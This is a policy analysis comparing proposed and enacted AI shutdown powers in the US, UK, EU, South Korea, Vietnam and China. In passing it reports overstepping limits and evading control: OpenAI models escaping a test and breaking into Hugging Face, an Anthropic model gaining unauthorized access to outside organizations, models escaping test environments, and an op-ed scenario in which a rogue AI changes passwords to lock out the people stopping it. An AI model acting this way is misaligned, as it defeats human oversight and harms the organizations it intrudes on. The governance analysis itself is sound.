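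The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not decide within five days, the request is treated as refused. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. It also gives customers no right to petition or appeal, although a customer filed the only known lawsuit against the June order.

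Homeland Security could fine a company up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations, such as failing to maintain the required controls, and up to $20 million a day for violating the provisions on emergency orders. At the maximum rate, a company that earns $500 million a year from its AI systems would owe that entire amount after 25 days. The largest AI companies could afford to refuse for longer, but the Attorney General could also ask a court to compel them to comply.

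One exemption could weaken the duty to keep a working switch. A violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this would give a company whose shutdown control failed in an emergency for technical reasons a month to repair it without penalty.

### What the bill leaves out

The bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restarting a system. It doesn't specify what a company must show, who would check the repair, or whether the system could return in stages. A company would have to negotiate these terms while its system was offline, as Anthropic did in June.

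The bill also relies on companies to carry out orders with their own controls. It gives the Secretary no authority over processors or a data center's electricity, and a data center operator that only rents out machines would not normally count as a covered company. A critical Washington Examiner op-ed, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), opens with a rogue AI that has locked out the people trying to stop it by changing the passwords on its own servers. A legal order to the company would then achieve little, and the bill provides no other way to intervene.

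The op-ed's main claim is that mandatory kill switches would themselves cause a disaster. The bill partly addresses this concern by requiring the agency to consider critical infrastructure and backup systems when it writes its rules, but the emergency provisions don't repeat that requirement. An official choosing between a slowdown and a shutdown would have to consider how serious and immediate the incident was, but wouldn't be explicitly required to consider how a sudden stop would affect a hospital or power grid that relied on the model.

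The bill gives users outside the United States even less consideration. The duty to notify users does not vary by country, so a European ministry would presumably receive the same message as a customer in Ohio. The bill does not require advance notice, an exemption for essential services abroad or consultation with allied governments, and it gives the State Department no formal role. A law called the AI Kill Switch Act would also make American diplomats' work harder. The day before the bill was introduced, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked them to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

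### Whether a cabinet secretary or a judge should decide

Lieu's best argument for his bill is the June order. He writes that Washington had to improvise with "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies", with no defined risk thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. He also compares the shutdown power to federal recalls of contaminated food, dangerous toys and defective cars. Recalled products usually have substitutes, and a recall seldom stops every unit worldwide at once, so the comparison supports having some shutdown power more than it supports this bill's design.

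Supporters also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters favored requiring companies to maintain a shutdown capability. But that requirement is the less controversial half of the bill. Judging by Lieu's office's description, the result does not measure support for letting a cabinet secretary order a shutdown without a judge.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that proposals for kill switches leave it "dangerously unclear" who can use them, what they shut off and when their use is justified. H.R. 9917 specifies who can order a shutdown but is vaguer about what the order covers, since it may include any of the four required actions and possibly others. The criticism applies most strongly to when a shutdown is justified, because the bill's definition of loss of control could cover both a minor software fault and a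 catastrophe. An official could use so broad a definition to punish a company. Frazier had already criticized the June order as arbitrary in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute.

Anthropic's draft would take the decision away from the executive. Politico published the confidential text on October 16, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes its main provisions. It differs from the AI Kill Switch Act on nearly every point:

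| | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| When | After an incident | Before the harm, if the risk is foreseeable and imminent |
| Least harm required | 10 deaths or $100 million in damage for unintended conduct; none for concealment, interference with a shutdown or loss of control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
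| Source of the danger | The AI system's conduct, or interference with a shutdown | A bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control |
| Other federal agencies | Keep their present powers | May not suspend a model |

Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the draft is preventive, but its threshold is much higher. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or outside evaluators, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. It would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model running.

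Under these rules, the government would probably have lost in June, given how little evidence it has offered. Anthropic, which the government had just shut down, has an obvious interest in that result. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic is more afraid of the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than of the government being unable to enforce them against everyone. The company's dispute with the Pentagon gives it some grounds for that fear.

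Critics also object to how the draft would check models. Companies would hire evaluators who certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects these evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price. Hashim, otherwise a harsh critic of the draft, approves of its provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research. Anthropic's spokesperson told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

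The main argument for letting an official decide is speed. According to Lieu, the OpenAI models carried out tens of thousands of actions during their escape, and a department that had to prepare a detailed case for a judge could lose hours or days. The June order showed how fast the executive can act, but also the drawback of such speed, since nobody outside the government had examined its evidence beforehand.

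Neither proposal takes a middle course, in which an order takes effect immediately but expires after some days unless a judge confirms it. Federal courts already have a similar rule for temporary restraining orders. An order issued without notice to the other side normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no time limit on orders, and a rule of this kind would add one.

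### California's route

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to be able to halt a model's training and every copy under their control, and to set out in advance the conditions under which they would do so. It gave no state official the means to shut down a model, although the state's attorney general could have sued. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?* therefore goes too far in calling it the most direct attempt to legislate a "government-accessible kill switch". The bill used the same measure as H.R. 9917, $100 million of computing at cloud prices. Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out the largest models without considering whether anyone was using them in risky settings.

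On November 18, 2026, Newsom released stronger proposals that would let the state order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI developers and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The plan follows dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

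These recommendations need legislation to take effect. Newsom leaves office in January, but his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on a bill, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

Because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, a California law could let a state official order the companies themselves to stop a model, not just block it for Californians. An order covering the whole service would cut off users in Texas, France and federal agencies. California would then have much of the power of a home country without responsibility for foreign policy or national defense. The companies would almost certainly challenge such an order in court.

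### The dispute over state laws, and where the bills stand

Congress could also prevent California from acting. Hashim writes that Anthropic's draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, has no such provision. It would require licensed outside evaluators to assess frontier models. As introduced in July, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would keep state laws where they protect people more than federal law does. Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no new bill text had followed.

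Lieu says he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling, but he accepts that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress has set a "reasonable standard". He is also drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) goes further, arguing that unless Congress acts, states have a moral duty to protect their citizens from AI.

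The Trump administration has so far relied on voluntary arrangements. In early August, the White House hosted AI companies to discuss a framework for reviewing the cyber capabilities of the most advanced models, building on the June executive order.

The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new members take their seats in January, when every unfinished bill lapses. If it doesn't pass, he can reintroduce it from a stronger position, because Democrats will hold the House majority in the new Congress. On November 18, House Democrats also elected him chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-highest post in the House.

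## The British proposal to shut down data centers

The AI Kill Switch Act targets the companies that develop and sell AI systems. Britain has no leading developer of general-purpose models, but it has many of the data centers where other countries' models run. By early June 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, had proposed an amendment that would give a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down those data centers, or AI systems inside them, in an emergency. Eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives, co-sponsored it. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, worked with Sobel on it.

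Sobel's amendment, new clause 12, would have become part of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as electricity and extends them to large data centers. The bill uses a data center's capacity as a rough measure of its importance. A minister told MPs that the rules for critical suppliers would partly cover smaller centers that essential services rely on, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026).

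### The clause and the five questions

The full text is in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

1. Who may order the stop? A Secretary of State, meaning a senior minister, could do so alone. But the clause would not create the power by itself. Regulations "may confer" it, so ministers would have to write those regulations first, and a government that disliked the idea could simply not write them.

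2. On what evidence? The minister would need "reasonable grounds to believe" three things: that there is a security or operational compromise of a network or information system the bill protects, that an AI system caused or contributed to it, and that it poses a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if it is reasonably likely to lead to large-scale disruption of essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The clause sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

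3. What exactly does the order cut, and for whom? It could cover a whole data center or an AI system that the center makes available to essential services or to "a substantial number" of people in the United Kingdom. Nothing in the clause requires the minister to choose the narrower order when it would be enough.

4. Who reviews the order? No judge would approve it in advance. Within seven days the minister would have to send Parliament a report with reasons and try to arrange a debate in both houses. The route to the High Court belongs to a separate set of enforcement powers. If an operator breaks the rules or seems about to, officials could close its premises or turn off its systems themselves. They would then have to give the operator written notice and tell it of its right to go to the High Court, which could cancel or change the requirements or order compensation. An operator that simply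 obeyed a shutdown order would not have this route. It could presumably still seek judicial review, the ordinary way to challenge a minister's decision, but that rarely leads to compensation.

5. How does it end? A data center could resume work only after it had reported on the incident and taken measures to prevent another. This is more than the American bill provides, though the clause doesn't specify who would approve the restart or how quickly.

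The clause would also require operators of any data center used to train or run AI systems to have equipment for carrying out a shutdown, keep a secure channel for receiving the minister's order, and hold regular emergency drills. Failure to comply would be a crime. Perez found that none of the AI rules now in force covers the servers running a system or their power supply, and these duties would fill that gap.

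### From the Commons to the Lords

The House of Commons debated the amendment on June 16, four days after the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic. The transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows that members were already thinking about the order. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, cited the withdrawal of Fable 5 when she asked how the government would protect its digital plans from foreign decisions. Sobel pointed out that the government can regulate data centers if they are in Britain.

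The government had not endorsed Sobel's clause, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, and the clause never came to a vote. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records three votes that day, all defeating other amendments. One would have required a strategy for reducing reliance on foreign technology, and it failed by 77 votes to 255. The Commons then passed the bill without the clause.

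Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the proposal in the House of Lords with Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding. Their version, in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), also covers "AI providers", meaning anyone who makes AI systems available on a substantial scale. Providers would have the same duties to prepare as data center operators. Anyone who broke the rules could face up to two years in prison. Clement-Jones also proposed a milder alternative, under which the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, could set safety standards for certain frontier models and suspend those that failed to meet them, with procedures for notice and appeal.

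Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that Clement-Jones called the last-resort power a "vital safety net" that could halt a runaway system "before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure". This slightly overstates the power, because both versions require a compromise to have already happened. A minister could act between the first intrusion and a blackout, but not merely because tests had shown a model to be dangerous.

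The Lords committee sat on September 1 and 3, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). It was a Grand Committee, which does not hold votes, so an amendment the government opposes cannot pass there.

On October 19 the government proposed an AI amendment of its own. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details to be settled through later regulations and consultation with industry. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalize those that refused. The law might cover a foreign developer because a British energy company used its model. The amendment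 was the closest the government came to answering Sobel, but it dealt with inspection and testing rather than shutdown.

Smith opposes the amendment and objects that it came at the last substantive stage, when Parliament had little time to examine it. She also cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK and 11 percent in the European Union, compared with the United States. Smith blames regulation for the delays, and a country that depends on foreign models has reason to worry about causing more.

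The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on November 24. Four days later, Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described it as proposed legislation, so ministers did not yet have a last-resort power under it.

### The directions already in the bill

The bill already contained a broader power than the one Sobel proposed. Clause 43 lets a Secretary of State direct a regulated organization to do or not do a particular thing when a problem with its network or information systems puts national security at risk. This seems to cover ordering a data center operator to disconnect a customer's machines. The minister would not have to show that AI was involved or that a catastrophe was likely.

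These directions may also be less public. In February the minister assured a Commons committee that Parliament would be able to scrutinize even redacted directions. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), he was more guarded in a letter on February 19, promising to give Parliament copies by default but to use other forms of scrutiny where national security made that impossible.

In August the government proposed extending clause 43 to other providers of essential goods and services. It also proposed a second kind of order, which *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) describes as a potential ban on buying from risky vendors. These "vendor-related directions" would let a minister, for example, forbid an electricity company to use a supplier's product or make it disable one already installed. The supplier and the computers that provide the service could be in any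 country. The minister would have to consider the order necessary and proportionate, and would normally consult both companies first. The minister could skip the consultation on national security grounds and forbid the companies to reveal that the order exists.

A British minister would therefore probably have legal authority to stop an AI system even if the bill passed without Sobel's clause. The clause would add preparation, a public account within a week and conditions for restarting. It also has a higher threshold than clause 43, so a minister in a hurry might well choose clause 43 and avoid the debate in Parliament.

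### A British order against an American model

Suppose an American AI company serves its European customers from rented halls in a data center in Slough, west of London, and from a data center in Norway. An online pharmacy, a Danish bank and an English county council rent other halls in the Slough building. Criminals with an account at the company use its model to break into a British electricity network, and the network's engineers fear a blackout.

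| British order | What it stops | What carries on | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down the AI system in Slough | The company's model in that building | The model in Norway, which can take over the criminals' requests | The company's lawful customers, until their requests move to Norway |
| Shut down the whole building | Every machine in it | The model in Norway, as before | The same customers, plus the pharmacy, the bank and the council |
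| Forbid the electricity network to use the model | The network's own use, wherever the model runs | The criminals' use | Nobody outside the network |

None of these orders would reliably end the attack. Closing the criminals' account would do more, and the company could do that without shutting down any machines. Britain could ask the company to close the account, or ask the United States to order it. The version in the Lords might let a minister order the company directly, since its definition of a widely deployed system depends on where the users are, not where the servers are. But Britain could enforce such an order only if the company had staff or property within its reach.

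Shutting down a whole data center, rather than only the machines running the dangerous system, would add a great deal of harm and almost no protection. A pharmacy, bank or council that used the data center could keep operating only if it had working copies of its systems elsewhere. A customer in Denmark could be unable to pay a bill because of a British decision about an American model. The order would make more sense if nobody could tell which machines were running the dangerous system, or if the people controlling them refused to cooperate.

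A minister who ordered a data center to shut down might not know in advance which other services, including public ones, would fail. Onwurah told the Commons that, by the competition regulator's estimate, Amazon and Microsoft together have 70 to 80 percent of the British public cloud market, and that the government does not track how much its own departments depend on them.

Britain is in a much stronger position if the criminals run an open-weight model on machines they rent in Slough. It can have those machines disconnected, which stops the attack at least until the criminals rent others.

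Sobel's wording fits this case badly. His definition of an emergency requires an AI system that the data center makes available to many people in Britain or to essential services, and a criminal's private copy is available to neither. The Lords version fixes this by including any AI system "operating from data centers", but its power to stop a single system still covers only widely deployed ones. Read literally, it would let the minister shut down the whole data center but not the criminals' machines alone. A direction under clause 43 would work better.

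### The campaigners' case and the objections

Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, argues that Britain is not truly sovereign over AI if it "can't pull the plug" on threats within its borders. According to Computer Weekly, he was thinking of criminals using British data centers for cyberattacks and of a developer building superintelligent AI in Britain. The case of the rented machines supports his argument about cyberattacks, at least if Parliament adopted the wider definition. The clause would do little about superintelligence, because a model still in training, however capable, would not trigger the power unless it had already contributed to a compromise of a protected system.

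ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* stresses that the clause could put the first definition of superintelligence into law. The word appears only in a list of topics for a report that ministers would have to give Parliament every six months, so it does not affect when they could order a shutdown. The group quotes Sobel's case for acting now, which is that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts". That is an argument for preparing early, and the drills and secure channels would help with that more than the definition would.

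According to the headline of Kelly's article, a kill switch "only solves half the problem", because British companies would still rely on foreign technology. New clause 12 would let a minister shut down an American model running in Slough, but it would not help the minister keep one running if the US government ordered it shut down.

Data center operators have practical grounds for objecting. Many of them rent out space, power and cooling, and do not see what software their tenants run. They can cut the electricity to a row of machines, but would need the tenant's help to find the ones running a particular model. The equipment the bill requires would also be a target for attackers. An intruder who gained control of the minister's channel might be able to shut down the building, which is the kind of disruption the bill is meant to prevent. Careful engineering, such as having staff confirm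 each order by a second route, could reduce this danger but would slow shutdowns.

An operator's lawyer would probably object first to how much the clause leaves to ministers. It doesn't define "a substantial number" of users, and it would let officials take "any other action necessary" against an operator they reasonably believe may be about to commit an offense. Computer Weekly reported that the government would have to give operators as much notice as possible of a planned shutdown, but the text requires notice only of action already taken. The Lords version also renumbers the clause without correcting the cross-references, so the duty to tell operators about the High Court now refers to the paragraph on prison terms. A data center's other tenants, such as a pharmacy or a bank, would have the weakest position, because neither version entitles them to notice and only the operator or the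 AI provider could apply to the High Court.

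## Shutdown powers already in force in the European Union, South Korea, Vietnam and China

The European Union, South Korea, Vietnam and China have already enacted shutdown powers written for AI, while Congress and the British Parliament are still debating such powers. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found that seven contain a binding requirement about stopping AI systems. Only three of those seven apply to a system while it is running.

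### How Perez counted

The forty include laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies whose main purpose is to govern AI. Perez left out laws about older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that only forbid certain outputs. He counted a provision if it lets an authority order a halt, requires a private party to carry one out, or requires a system's maker to build in a way to halt it. He did not count provisions for suspending a single user, because the system keeps running for everyone else.

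The seven are the EU's AI Act, two South Korean laws, Vietnam's AI law, two sets of Chinese rules and California's AI Transparency Act. The California law counts even though its provision is modest. If a business alters an AI system it has licensed so that the system can no longer label its output as AI-made, the provider must revoke that license within 96 hours, but the system keeps running for all other customers.

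The total of forty makes such requirements look rarer than they are, because thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots and several others are company policies or voluntary standards, which could hardly give a government the power to halt an AI system. Seven of the sixteen rows for national and regional instruments in Perez's table contain a binding requirement. His narrower finding, that only the AI Act, the older of the two Korean laws and Vietnam's law cover a system that is already running, holds up better. The main European provisions that do so do not apply yet.

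### The European stop button and the duty to suspend

The AI Act has its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems. These are systems for certain sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants, and systems that serve as safety components in products such as medical devices. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those of OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral. It provides for a stop at four levels:

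| Provision | Who acts | On what ground | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14: built-in stop button | The person whom the deployer assigns to oversee a high-risk system | That person's own judgment | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 26: suspension of use | The deployer of a high-risk system | Reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions | December 2027 or August 2028 |
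| Articles 79 to 83: withdrawal or recall of a system | A national authority | A breach of the Act, or a danger from a system that complies with it | August 2026 |
| Article 93: withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | The European Commission, the EU's executive | "Where necessary and appropriate" | August 2026 |

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, to include a stop button or something similar that halts the system "in a safe state". The Act doesn't define a safe state. Almost any halt is safe for a program that ranks job applications, but stopping an agent halfway through moving patient records between two databases could leave some patients with no complete record in either. Only the deployer's staff are meant to use the button, and Article 14 doesn't give any public authority the power to order them to press it.

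The duty to suspend in Article 26 depends on the deployer noticing a danger, but the deployer usually cannot inspect the model, and the provider writes the instructions for use. A hospital that suspended its triage system would have to inform the provider and the national authority, but other hospitals could continue to use the same system. Perez points out that the Act sets the order in which the parties must notify one another of a problem but doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

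The duty to act can also move away from the company best able to carry it out. If a German firm puts its own name on an American company's triage system, the German firm becomes the provider and must disable or recall the system if it breaks the rules. The American company may still run the system on its own servers. It must give the German firm reasonable technical access, but the Act ties this access mainly to certifying the system and does not mention stopping it.

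These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, to systems with sensitive purposes and from August 2, 2027, to AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the first date to December 2, 2027, and the second to August 2, 2028. The technical standards and the national authorities were both late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published one of the standards by October 2026.

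Some systems may never be required to have a stop button. If a provider puts a job-screening system on sale before the new date, the high-risk rules do not apply to it until its design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling copies. This exemption gives companies a reason to release a system early and then avoid major changes, including some that might make it safer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

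### How one country's order spreads to the other 26

Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, regulators that can have unsafe products taken off sale. If one of them finds that an AI system presents a risk and breaks the Act, Article 79 requires it to order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the operator does too little, the authority must restrict the system on its national market. The Act's definition of a recall includes "disabling the use" of a system that a deployer already has, so a recall could stop a running system, although Perez treats this as a power over sales only.

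These powers have applied since August, but there is little to enforce with them until the high-risk rules take effect. The main exception is the list of prohibited practices. Since December 2, 2026, the list has included AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

Suppose a Dutch company sells an app of this kind, built on another firm's open-weight model, and ignores an order from the Spanish authority to withdraw it. Spain then bans the app from its own market. According to SpringLex's copy of *Article 79*, an authority must inform the Commission and the other member states if the violation extends beyond its country's borders. They have 30 days to object if the case involves a prohibited practice and three months otherwise, according to SpringLex's *Article 81 Union safeguard procedure*. If nobody objects, the ban counts as justified under the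 Act, and the other authorities must also restrict the app.

If the Netherlands objects, the Commission consults Spain and the company and then decides. It has 60 days from Spain's notification in a case like this and six months in others. According to the European Commission's *Article 81*, all member states must take restrictive action if the measure is justified, and Spain must withdraw it if it isn't. One country's decision can therefore take a product off the market in all 27 countries, but for an ordinary violation, the app might be illegal in Spain and still on sale in Portugal for half a year.

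If a system complies with the Act but turns out to be dangerous anyway, Article 82 lets a national authority require the operator to remove the danger. The Commission then decides whether the national measure was justified and may propose others, but other EU countries have no automatic duty to follow. This gap is odd, because a quick common response would be useful against a danger that the rules failed to anticipate.

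Spain could not have used this procedure against ChatGPT. The July amendments give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act on general-purpose AI, exclusive authority over most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT and Claude. Exceptions include AI for critical infrastructure and AI in regulated products. Where the AI Office has exclusive authority, a national authority that suspects a violation can only ask the office to investigate, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

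If the AI Office acts, it can withdraw or recall the system after notifying the authority in each affected national market. Before it formally finds a violation, it must show the company its preliminary findings. The company can offer commitments, which the office may make binding to close the case, and can also challenge a decision in the EU's Court of Justice. A company that defies an order may have to pay up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

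This arrangement protects companies from 27 separate orders and gives them more procedural rights than Anthropic had in June. It also leaves national governments with no fast way to use the AI Act against the most widely used chatbots. To act quickly, a government would have to rely on another law, and Italy has already used data protection law against foreign chatbots.

### The Commission's power over models

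Article 93 is the only binding provision in Perez's survey that applies to a general-purpose model itself. It lets the Commission request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The request is closer to an order, because a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request measures to reduce a risk only after it has evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, meaning roughly a danger on the scale of the whole EU. Withdrawal, though it is the harshest measure, only has to be necessary and appropriate. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first but doesn't have to. In practice, the general principle of proportionality in EU law would probably require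 strong evidence for a withdrawal.

A large company might also decide to pay the fine. With an annual turnover of €10 billion, it would owe at most €300 million, which could be less than the European market is worth to it. The daily penalties in the July amendments apply to systems the AI Office supervises, so the Commission would have more leverage over the ChatGPT app than over the model behind it.

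A withdrawal under Article 93 applies only to the EU market. If the Commission had an American model withdrawn, people in Brazil could still use it, and the same would be true of a model from Mistral. France, as Mistral's home state, could in principle pass a law to stop its models everywhere, but the AI Act uses only the powers of a market state.

A voluntary code of practice partly covers the period before the Commission acts. Companies that sign it promise to hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable. The listed risks include people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. But each company decides whether the risks of its own models are acceptable.

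### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has so far taken only the first steps toward using its powers over models. In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and one of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The original report, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), called the inquiries the first test of enforcement.

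A European Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing the replies. It has therefore not asked either company to withdraw a model over these incidents. The Commission also wants to know whether the models broke into any organization based in the EU. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

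The Commission may not have the power to act. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies were running tests when the break-ins happened. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, October 2026). People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

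The Act's wording supports arguments on both sides. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and these tests reached other organizations' real servers. But that phrase seems to refer to deliberate trials outside the laboratory, not accidental escapes. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that stem from a model's development. This duty would mean little if it did not apply before release. The argument is easier to make about a model that was already on sale than about the unreleased one in OpenAI's test.

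If the companies' lawyers are right, the Commission could have a model withdrawn from European customers but could not intervene while its developer was testing a more capable one. The American AI Kill Switch Act has the same gap, and its exclusion for testing may also cover the OpenAI escape.

### South Korea's emergency shutdown request

South Korea has had a shutdown provision since 2020. Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency ask those who develop, use or provide an intelligent information service to activate an "emergency shutdown". The agency head can make this request when harm to people's lives or bodies is imminent, and recipients must comply unless they have good cause not to.

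This is one of the few triggers in Perez's survey that depend on the danger rather than on a company's assessment or a breach of the rules. An agency can act before anyone is hurt, whereas the American bill would in some cases require the Secretary of Homeland Security to wait until someone is. The agency can also make its request to a user. If an American model were giving dangerous doses to patients in Seoul, the health ministry could ask the hospital to stop using it, even if the American company had no staff in Korea.

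The arrangement's weakness is preparation. The science minister may recommend that companies build an emergency shutdown function but cannot require it under this article. A company without one could plausibly argue that it had good cause for not complying with a request. No agency is in charge, so two ministries could send conflicting requests, or each could assume that the other was acting. Perez doubts that the arrangement could cope with a real emergency, and he gives no example of an agency using it.

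South Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, does little to fix this. The science minister can order a company to stop or correct a violation of its safety duties, but only after an investigation, and a company that disobeys faces an administrative fine. The law mentions the emergency shutdown once, in a provision that funds research into how to implement it. Legislators apparently still considered the technical side unsettled when they enacted the law in January 2025, more than four years after creating the shutdown power.

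### Vietnam's suspension and recall power

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect on March 1, 2026. Perez considers its division of responsibilities the most complete of any national instrument he surveyed. After a serious incident, Article 12 requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help repair the system. The responsible state agency can require a temporary suspension, a recall or a reassessment "when necessary", without first giving the company a chance to act.

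Article 35 contains a more preventive power, but only for a transitional period. Systems that were already running when the law took effect have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health care, education and finance. During that time, the state authority can have such a system suspended or terminated if it determines that the system poses a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred.

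Vietnam can therefore act early against an old system but apparently must wait for a serious incident before acting against a new one, even though the newest models are often the least understood. The power to act early against old systems lapses when the transitional period ends. The law also does not specify what a reassessment must show before a suspended system may run again. Vietnam's powers had been in force for only seven months when Perez finished the current version of his article, which describes no case of their use.

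If a foreign provider has no money or staff in Vietnam, the authorities may have to rely on Vietnamese deployers or on blocking, as Brazil would in the first example.

### China's suspension orders

China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators suspend a service, but they are mainly about controlling information. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it and correct the problem, for example by training the model further. The authorities normally begin with warnings, public criticism and an order to correct the problem by a deadline, but Article 21 lets them order the provider to suspend the service if it refuses to make corrections or the circumstances are serious.

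In China, several departments share the power to suspend an AI service, each acting under its own laws. A suspension applies to the service and not to the model, so if the authorities suspended a Chinese company's chatbot, people abroad could keep running any model whose weights the company had already published, although China is the company's home state.

A second set of rules, in force since July 15, 2026, covers AI services that imitate human interaction, such as companion chatbots. Article 24 is closer to a safety rule. It requires a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit the service's functions or stop it, and to store the relevant records. Under Article 30, the authorities can have new registrations or related services suspended, and can order the service to stop if the provider refuses to make corrections. Providers must also set security requirements in advance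 for ending a service, and notify users before it ends. Perez found no other instrument with even a partial rule on what to preserve after a shutdown.

He gives no example of a suspension order under either set of rules. But he studied the texts of the rules, not the regulators' enforcement records, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that no orders were issued, especially under the 2023 rules, which had been in force for more than three years.

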